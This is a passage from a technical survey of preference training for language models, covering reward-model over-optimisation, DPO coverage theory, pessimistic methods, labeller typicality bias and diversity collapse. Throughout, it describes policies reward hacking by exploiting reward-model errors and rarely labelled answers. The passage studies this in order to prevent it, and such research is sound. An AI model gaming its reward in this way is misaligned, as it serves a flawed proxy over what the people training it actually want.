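Part of the reason is chance. If C is really half a point worse than A, a labeller will still prefer C 38% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. With three independent comparisons, C wins at least two of them 32% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those labels will rank it above A. With a hundred comparisons, the chance that C wins 53 or more, enough to give it a fitted lead of 0.1, is well under 1%.

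A reward model generalises from features of responses rather than scoring each response separately, and the pairs may not show which features matter. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues call the resulting failure reward misgeneralisation, in which the model fits the labels by using features, such as length, that people were not rewarding. If the best explanations of autumn leaves in the data also have headings, the labels are equally consistent with "headings are good" and "accurate chemistry is good". Labelling an answer with headings and wrong chemistry would separate the two, but collecting more pairs of the same kind would not.

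Optimisation then selects for the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the simplest version, in which the learned score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. For a response whose score is some amount above average, the expected true advantage is that amount multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

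If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is noise. Under this model, the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be worse than they are in this model, for instance by growing as the policy moves away from the labelled responses.

Reward models seem to score unusual answers less reliably. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, does not change the model's weights, so any drop in accuracy comes from selection. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With more answers to choose from, the selected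 one was more often an unusual answer that the reward model overrated.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported an early case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They normally kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest play and refitting the reward predictor, but in one variant they collected all the comparisons at the start. The predictor then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's later play differed from the clips the predictor had been fitted to. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies of the same shots. Labelling mistakes did not cause this, because the labels came from the game's real score. The agents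 started from random play, so the gap between their early and late behaviour was much wider than it is for a language model that starts out fluent.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the labellers' place and supplied the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the learned reward went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

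$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\gamma\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\gamma$ and returns to zero, the initial policy's level, at twice that distance. The curve's formula was chosen using samples of up to 1,000 responses and then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

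More data raised the peak gold reward and reduced the decline that followed. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially. The KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward at a given divergence, and its effect resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it agrees with the three-answer example, where β determines how far the policy moves towards C and does not affect C's score.

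How far a policy can usefully go therefore depends on the data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others, so the most a policy can do is pick the best response among those $2M$. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

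$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further divergence cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The limit also grows very slowly with data. If $p=1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored samples, not trained policies. The proof also assumes that developers pick pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it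 does not cover pairs chosen during training.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues trained several models with DPO for multiple passes over the data and compared each version with the initial model. The win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so the loss on them is a poor measure of the new responses the policy has begun to write.

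Most variants of DPO also over-optimise when the penalty is weak. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compared a range of them at β = 0.01 on two datasets. Only χPO and the paper's new method, which reweights the stored pairs, avoided over-optimisation.

χPO, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) introduced, adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. The KL penalty rises only with the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but the chi-squared term grows with the ratio itself, which makes large departures much more expensive. In the three-answer example at β = 0.02, the combined penalty gives C 39% instead of 94%, and the mean true reward is 0.80 instead of 0.53. The policy still moves towards the bad answer, but much less far.

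Some of DPO's errors come from the limits of the network rather than from missing data. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent the optimum for any reward, which a network with a limited number of parameters cannot do. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO finds the right policy if the true reward is among those the network can express as an implicit reward, and gives unreliable results otherwise.

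### Measuring coverage

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed record of past actions, has a standard way of measuring gaps in data. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the data produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is large if the policy often writes something that the data rarely contain. A concentrability coefficient summarises this ratio in one number. Barla and colleagues use its average over the policy's own responses:

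$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the policy and the data source match. Suppose the reference model supplied the pairs in the three-answer example. A policy that writes only A and B, in their original proportions, has a coefficient of 1.1, and one that writes only C has a coefficient of 10. If the reference model wrote C once in a thousand samples, the coefficient for the C-only policy would be 1,000.

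Researchers judge training methods by which coefficient appears in their guarantees. Under single-policy concentrability, a method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover, so the pairs need to include good answers. Under all-policy concentrability, the guarantee depends on the worst coefficient of any policy, so the pairs must include every answer the model might give, even terrible ones. No text dataset comes close to that. DPO has an all-policy guarantee, while χPO has a single-policy guarantee only if the reference model generated the responses in the pairs.

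Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to explain why reinforcement learning often beats DPO when both start from the same preference pairs. They assume that the reference model produced the data, and they measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning. They call reinforcement learning online because it samples from the current policy, but no judge labels those samples, and the reward model is still trained on the original pairs.

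The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true rewards have a bound. It also assumes that each method has learned the reward with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. For reinforcement learning, the learned reward must also stay within some limit $R'$, which developers can enforce by clipping. The shortfalls from the best possible value of the penalised objective are then at most of the order of

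$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

Reinforcement learning gets the smaller constant because, when the reward is bounded, the KL divergence of its optimal policy from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$.

A counterexample with three responses shows that DPO has no such limit. The reference model writes only two of them. In a simple version, it writes each half the time, both have a true reward of zero and β is 0.1, so the ideal policy is the reference model. Suppose DPO learns an implicit reward for each that is too low by 0.01. That multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$ and leaves 9.5% for the third response, which the data never contained. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite. DPO's loss does not reflect this, because it is computed only on responses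 in the pairs. Reinforcement learning would sample the third response from the policy and penalize it.

Song and colleagues show that if a model's features generalise in the right way, DPO can raise the probability of a best response that appears in no training pair, even while it lowers the probability of both responses in the pairs. Without that kind of generalisation, DPO can just as well raise the probability of a poor response.

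The local guarantee still lets the policy move far from the reference model. With β = 0.1 and learned rewards of at most 1.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 22, enough for a policy that always gives a single response which the reference model would write once in 3.6 billion samples. Good coverage does not prevent hacking by itself either. The three-answer example has global coverage with a constant of 10, and the learned reward's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.036, yet at β = 0.02 the optimal policy almost always answers C. The average error is small because all of the error is on one answer that makes up a tenth of the data. The theorem therefore supports sampling from the policy during training, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is safe from errors in the reward model.

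Song and colleagues used the result to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples of the current policy. Those samples don't have to be labelled or scored, so HyPO needs no reward model. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% under DPO to 46.4% for a model of 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one of 2.8 billion. It also reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning with a reward model still had a higher win rate on this task.

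The gains on general chat were smaller. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO can keep the policy from drifting to responses that neither the pairs nor the reference model support, but its unlabeled samples cannot show that C is a bad answer.

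### When a rare answer wins or loses by luck

Developers often train on pairs that other models wrote, so an answer can be common for the reference model but rare in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two kinds of reward hacking that can result. In Type I, training promotes a poor answer that, like C in the example, looks good by chance because it has few labels. In Type II, training suppresses a good answer that looks bad for the same reason. Suppose C had a true reward of 1.5 but lost its few comparisons and received a score of 0.8. At β = 0.1, its share would fall from 10% to 1.5%, and the mean true reward would drop from 1.05 to 1.01. This stretches the usual meaning of hacking, since the policy exploits no overrated answer, but the policy does gain learned reward while losing true reward. Training also makes C rarer in later samples, so gaps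 in the data can contribute to exploration collapse.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both types can occur with any number of pairs. For any dataset size, there is a problem with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1 in which, with a probability of at least 9.9%, a single misleading comparison makes DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant without a reference model) lose more than 0.15 of true reward, even though most of the data concern the best answer. χPO also fails for β up to 1/3. This does not contradict its guarantee, because the reference model did not write the pairs in this example. A similar problem exists for Type II, where the initial model is already the best available and training makes it worse by more than 0.1.

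Keeping the policy close to the reference model is not enough in these cases, because the penalty takes no account of how many labels an answer has. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I, called POWER, drops the reference model and trains against a hostile choice of reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;L_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]+\beta H_w(\pi)\Big)$$

$L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs, $\pi'$ is a baseline policy and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. The inner minimisation finds a reward function that fits the labels while making the policy's reward as low as possible relative to the baseline's. If a response has a thousand comparisons, changing its reward would make the fit much worse, so its reward barely moves. A response with one comparison can receive a much lower reward with almost no effect on the fit, and the policy learns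 to avoid it. The last term, $H_w$, is a weighted entropy that spreads the policy's probability across more responses. Rashidinejad and Tian weight each response by the inverse of its length, which discourages padding.

Under certain conditions, this contest reduces to a single loss similar to DPO's, but with length-adjusted probabilities and an extra term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. POWER has a single-policy guarantee. With enough caution, it finds the best policy in the Type I problem above, but it loses more than 0.2 in the Type II problem.

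Rashidinejad and Tian therefore added dynamic labels. Each label starts as the labeller recorded it and then shifts towards the model's current preference, which shrinks the update. The model learns the labels of common pairs before they shift much, but the labels of rare pairs shift before the model learns them, so it stays near its original preference on those pairs.

The combined method, POWER-DL, performed best in the setting where the problem should, in theory, be most severe. Trained on about 7,000 pairs written by other models, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.5% for DPO. When the initial model had written the responses itself, POWER-DL led DPO by five or six points, and other methods beat it on some measures. Part of the gain probably comes from adjusting for length, because SimPO also does that and reached 25.4% in the first test.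 POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6%. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers and don't measure reward hacking directly. Mathematics provides better evidence, because POWER-DL maintained or improved the models' scores there, while DPO and SimPO sometimes lowered them considerably.

### Pessimism

POWER applies pessimism, a general principle of offline reinforcement learning. If a learner cannot try an action to learn its value, it should assume a value near the low end of what the data allow. This is the opposite of the optimism that a learner needs to explore.

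Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived how large the deduction should be. They replace the single score of a response by a probability distribution over possible scores. If that distribution is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r=m-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

In the example, suppose A and B have no uncertainty and C has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At β = 0.1, C's reward becomes 0.65, its share of the optimum falls from 23% to 0.3%, and the mean true reward rises to almost 1. Two older rules are extreme cases of the general formula, with averaging the scores of several reward models corresponding to a very large β and taking the lowest score to a very small one. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same β for the deduction and the KL penalty for simplicity,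 and they did not test the formula on a language model.

$s$ is hard to estimate. The usual estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained reward models. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The models may also share a mistake, since they are trained on the same pairs. If they all score C too high and their scores differ by only 0.05, the deduction is about 0.01 and C keeps 21% of the optimum.

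Barla and colleagues apply the idea to DPO by training several policies on separate parts of the data. To generate text, their method, PEPO, gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, after an adjustment, and then rescales the probabilities. PEPO has a single-policy guarantee even when nobody knows which models wrote the pairs. However, the guarantee covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it is almost uninformative for real text. In practice, PEPO's win rate over the initial model levelled off during training, while DPO's collapsed. At its best, PEPO reached 76.1% on a Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO. PEPO is awkward to use as a middle stage of training because it produces several policies that must run together instead of one trained model.

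Other methods measure how unusual a response is. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. In their mathematics test with 512 answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. The reward model was making the choice of answers worse on BigBench-Hard, and the method helped largely by counteracting it.

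Miao and colleagues train a reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. In the features that remain, they find that hacked responses lie far from the reference model's responses. They find this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to label the hacked responses. They then penalise that distance, and prove that doing so is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

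All these methods penalise responses for being uncertain or unusual, and excellent answers can be both. Even if C's true reward were 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 would still reduce its share to 0.3%. Pessimism guards against Type I errors but risks making Type II errors permanent, and one argument is that conservative training also makes later hacking worse. Only more labels on C can show whether it is a good answer or a bad one, and the labelling process must be able to record that an unusual answer is better.

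## Labelling and selecting pairs so that unusual good answers can win

More labels correct random errors on answers that appear in only a few comparisons. They don't help if labellers favour familiar answers, because the extra labels have the same bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They argue that it narrows the range of answers a model gives even when the reward model fits the labels perfectly and optimisation is free of errors. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the effect persists as preference data grows.

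The hypothesis comes from psychology. People tend to like what is familiar, and they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. A labeller comparing two equally good jokes will therefore tend to pick the one that sounds more like other jokes.

### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues write the reward that labellers express as a sum:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

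The first term is the true reward. The second is a proxy for familiarity, since a model trained on a huge body of text should give conventional wording a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the entropy weight in soft preference learning) is positive if labellers favour familiar text. The noise $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

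To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. When one response was more probable than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model, which is a probability of about 59%.

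Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more likely under a base model and more helpful to a reader, so part of the estimated bias may be good judgement. The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* also tests five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred response had the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched for correctness and base models may simply assign higher probability to better answers. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so replacing human labellers with a model may not remove the bias.

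Even a slight labelling bias matters once the objective amplifies it. In the earlier example of two equally good explanations of autumn leaves, the chlorophyll version is fifteen times as common in the reference model as the one about shorter days. With unbiased labels, the optimum keeps this ratio at 15 to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the common version gets a bonus of $0.05\times\ln 15$, or 0.14 points, and labellers choose it 53% of the time, which hardly anyone would notice in the data. But the optimum moves to 58 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, and to 11 million to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

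Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives the general rule:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent $\gamma$ larger than 1, so among equally good answers the policy shifts towards the one that is most likely under the reference model. This shift is also a mild form of reward hacking, because the more familiar answers are no better than the others.

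Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but this formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Putting their value of 0.57 straight into it would therefore be a mistake, giving an exponent of 6.7 at $\beta=0.1$. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight is 0.0057 and the exponent is only 1.06. This still matters because whole responses differ enormously in probability. A familiarity gap of one standard deviation gives the more familiar response odds of 1.42 to 1 with labellers, and multiplies its odds at the optimum by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33.

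It is harder to say how much of the narrowing in real models comes from the labels. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at several stages of training of Tulu 3, a family of open models. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%, the model fine-tuned on example conversations scored 20.8%, and the model then trained with DPO scored 10.8%. The larger drop came before any training on preference pairs. DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety, but the measurements don't show how much of that was due to the labellers' bias and how much to the DPO objective's own tendency to concentrate on fewer answers.

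In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using plain requests such as "Write a story". Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words. Half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels. The eleven words are rare in the pretraining text of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public training data. They appear in 3% of the stories among its example conversations, 8% of the preferred stories in its DPO pairs and 11% of the stories in its reinforcement learning data. This looks more like a habit learned from about 3,000 later examples than a return to the most familiar fiction.

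Typicality bias could still have played a part. The frequency of a word in a corpus is not its probability after "Write a story", and the reference model in preference training has usually already been fine-tuned, so it may tend to write about lighthouses before preference training begins. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, so it is unclear whether the lighthouse stories were preferred because of the lighthouse.

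### Choosing a rare response from the good ones

When a reward model labels the responses, developers usually sample several for each prompt and train the language model to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. An unusual answer that scores slightly below the top is then never the preferred response. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the pair is chosen.

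Their method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses from the model and scores each one. It then sets a margin equal to a fraction $\rho$ of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within that margin of the top score form the good group, and those within it of the bottom score form the poor group. DivPO takes the rarest response in the good group as preferred and the most common response in the poor group as rejected. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, infrequent words, or another language model's judgement of which response differs most from the rest.

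Here is an invented pool of six answers to the question about autumn leaves. Rarity is an answer's negative log-probability, so a higher number means a rarer answer.

| Response | Score | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: chlorophyll breaks down and uncovers yellow | 2.0 | 20 |
| B: the same, plus a sentence on red pigments | 1.9 | 23 |
| C: the tree reclaims nutrients before winter | 1.6 | 31 |
| D: a vague remark about the seasons | 0.9 | 24 |
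| E: frost paints the leaves | 0.3 | 19 |
| F: a garbled list of pigments | 0.0 | 35 |

The scores span 2.0 points, so at $\rho=25\%$ the margin is 0.5. The good group is A, B and C, the poor group is E and F, and D is left out. DivPO trains the model to prefer C to E. The usual method would train it to prefer A to F, which promotes an answer the model already gives often and suppresses one it almost never gives. If C is really as good as A and scored 0.4 points lower only because its wording is less familiar, the 0.5 margin keeps it in the good group despite that bias. At $\rho=10\%$ the margin would be only 0.2, which would exclude C, and the pair would be B over F.

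This rule favours rare responses, which are the ones a reward model scores least reliably. If the reward model had mistakenly given F a score of 1.7, F would have been the rarest response in the good group and DivPO would have trained the model to write garbled lists, while the usual method would still have preferred A. For creative writing, the scores may hardly separate good responses from bad ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on a benchmark of subjective writing preferences, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%.

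Lanchantin and colleagues got their clearest result on a task where this problem hardly arises. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and a program gave full reward to any answer in the right format. Before training on the task, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table gives the number of distinct values as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes, for 10,000 samples. The DivPO results use word frequency to measure rarity. The quality score comes from a separate reward model, ArmoRM.

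| Training | Distinct values | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, offline | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 0.141 |

The fall in diversity from the original model to offline DPO is doubtful. Only 46% of the original model's answers were valid, and a smaller set of answers tends to contain proportionally fewer repeats. Offline DPO produced about 2,000 distinct values per attribute, while the original model produced about 1,100. The collapse under online DPO is real and has the form of exploration collapse, because each round draws its pairs from a model that the previous round has narrowed. With DivPO, the online version produced more varied answers than the offline version.

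In a second task, which used a learned reward, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those from DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words and scored about 2% lower. ArmoRM both selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the grades could not show whether the policy had learned to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

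Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, build the preference for rarity into the loss instead. They measure how much each response differs from the others for the same prompt and use that difference in the training objective, so that the model learns more from rare, high-quality examples. This avoids relying on a single pair for each prompt, but it still requires knowing which rare examples are good.

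### Getting unusual answers into the pool

A selection rule can only pick from answers that the model produced. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore take candidates from both the base model and the instruction-tuned one. In their method, REDIPO, the instruction-tuned model rewrites the base model's answers, and a filter removes candidates that are unsafe or follow instructions poorly. The pairs favour responses that add something different.

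Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling gets varied candidates from the trained model itself by asking for, say, five responses, each with its probability. They argue that a narrowed model has a most likely reply to every prompt, but that the most likely reply to a different prompt may itself contain variety. For example, a model asked for a joke about coffee may always tell the one about the coffee that got mugged, but if it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, its most likely reply is a list of different jokes.

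They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's whole distribution if it is long enough and the stated probabilities are right. The probabilities aren't guaranteed to be right, because the model writes them as text. In one test, however, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US states, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states occur in a pretraining corpus, whereas ordinary prompting produced California about 95% of the time.

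The next table compares three ways of asking for creative writing, with scores averaged over several models. The score is calculated from embeddings and measures how much the responses differ in meaning, up to a maximum of 100.

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

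Verbalized sampling multiplies diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct prompting, but simply asking for five responses achieves 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were on a four-point scale. Also asking for each response's probability, as verbalized sampling does, raised the score more for stories (from 2.76 to 3.06) than for jokes (from 2.93 to 3.01). With direct prompting, the scores were 2.74 for stories and 1.83 for jokes.

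Other tests are less favourable to asking the model for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many valid answers and let GPT-4o give up to 100 of them. The original verbalized sampling prompt recovered 78% of the answers, while simply asking for all of them recovered 93%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 89% and 92%. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models asked for several stories at once still wrote stories that varied much less in meaning than those from base models, and that the gap was mostly wider for larger models.

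Quality can suffer too, especially in small models. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1-mini's average story score fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 66. On poems, a version in which the model reasons before writing the list gave more variety and avoided the loss of quality.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of preference data, places verbalized sampling at the stage where developers gather candidates and DivPO at the later stage where they choose among them. Combining the two makes sense because the first supplies unusual answers and the second lets them win. But Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on finished models and left its use for exploration in reinforcement learning to future work. In their closest test of training, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems under each prompting method, and Qwen2.5-7B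 was fine-tuned on the results. It averaged 26.1% on three benchmarks with problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. That training used worked solutions instead of preference pairs, so no reward model scored the unusual candidates.

### Patterns that word counts miss

Most of these results measure variety by words or embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined two features of stories that such measures can miss: the emotional arc, such as a loss followed by consolation, and the opening type, such as a description of a place or the middle of a conversation. Variety in both collapsed, even in models trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that hacks and amplifies implicit signals in the preferences.

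DivPO's procedure suggests how that could happen. If labellers mildly favour consoling endings, 80% of the stories in the good group might end that way, compared with 40% in the poor group. If DivPO then picks stories by rare wording, without regard to endings, in 48% of pairs the preferred story will have a consoling ending and the rejected one won't, while the reverse will be true in 8%. Training on these pairs would encourage the model to vary its vocabulary, but also to write consoling endings. A developer who checked only the number of distinct words would miss the shift towards consoling endings.

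Variety of wording is an unreliable guide to variety of meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, over OLMo 3's training stages, variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. For stories, the effective number of distinct outputs dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6, although the trained models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that preference tuning reduced variety of sentence structure but preserved variety of meaning. Among outputs that met a quality threshold, the tuned models showed more variety of meaning because they produced more good outputs. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) reports that common diversity measures and some reward models favour short texts, so choosing pairs with them can train a model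 to write less. To prevent this, the paper controls for length when choosing pairs.

The choice of measure can also distort comparisons between selection rules. In the five-word task, DivPO raised the number of distinct words by 35.1% over the original model when it chose pairs by probability, but by only 2% when a language model judged which responses were most different. Lanchantin and colleagues rank the probability rule first, but if the judge selected for differences in theme, a count of distinct words would capture little of the resulting diversity.

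Some measures are closer to what readers notice, and DivPO can use any measure that ranks the responses in a pool. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) has a language model label each story by categories such as genre and tone, and checks those labels against human ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) trains a model to judge how similar two narratives are. The model's agreement with human judges stayed about the same when GPT-5 first reduced the stories to their narrative components, so it does not seem to rely on style.

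A developer who knows that endings matter could also pair stories that have the same kind of ending, much as Zhang and colleagues matched responses on correctness. The pairs would then carry no direct signal about endings. Developers can also match stories on emotional arcs and openings now that someone has examined these features, but a pattern that nobody has labelled will still pass from the scores into the pairs.

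## Choosing which responses to have compared

Each label costs money, and some comparisons are more informative than others. Suppose a developer can afford one more label on the question about autumn leaves, and the model has written sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs. Comparing two near-copies of the chlorophyll explanation would provide almost no information, while comparing one of them with an unusual answer might reveal that the reward model scores the unusual answer wrongly.

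The standard practice, passive sampling, is to draw one response from the language model, keep drawing until a second response differs from the first, and send both to a labeller. Common answers are therefore mostly compared with other common answers. An answer that the model gives in 2% of its samples appears in only about 4% of pairs, which is one way gaps arise in preference data. Active methods use the labels collected so far to decide which pair to label next.

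### Thompson sampling and dueling bandits

One of these methods, Thompson sampling, goes back to medical trials. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, worked out how small samples from different treatments could help plan further research. In the modern version, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. It draws one rate from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result.

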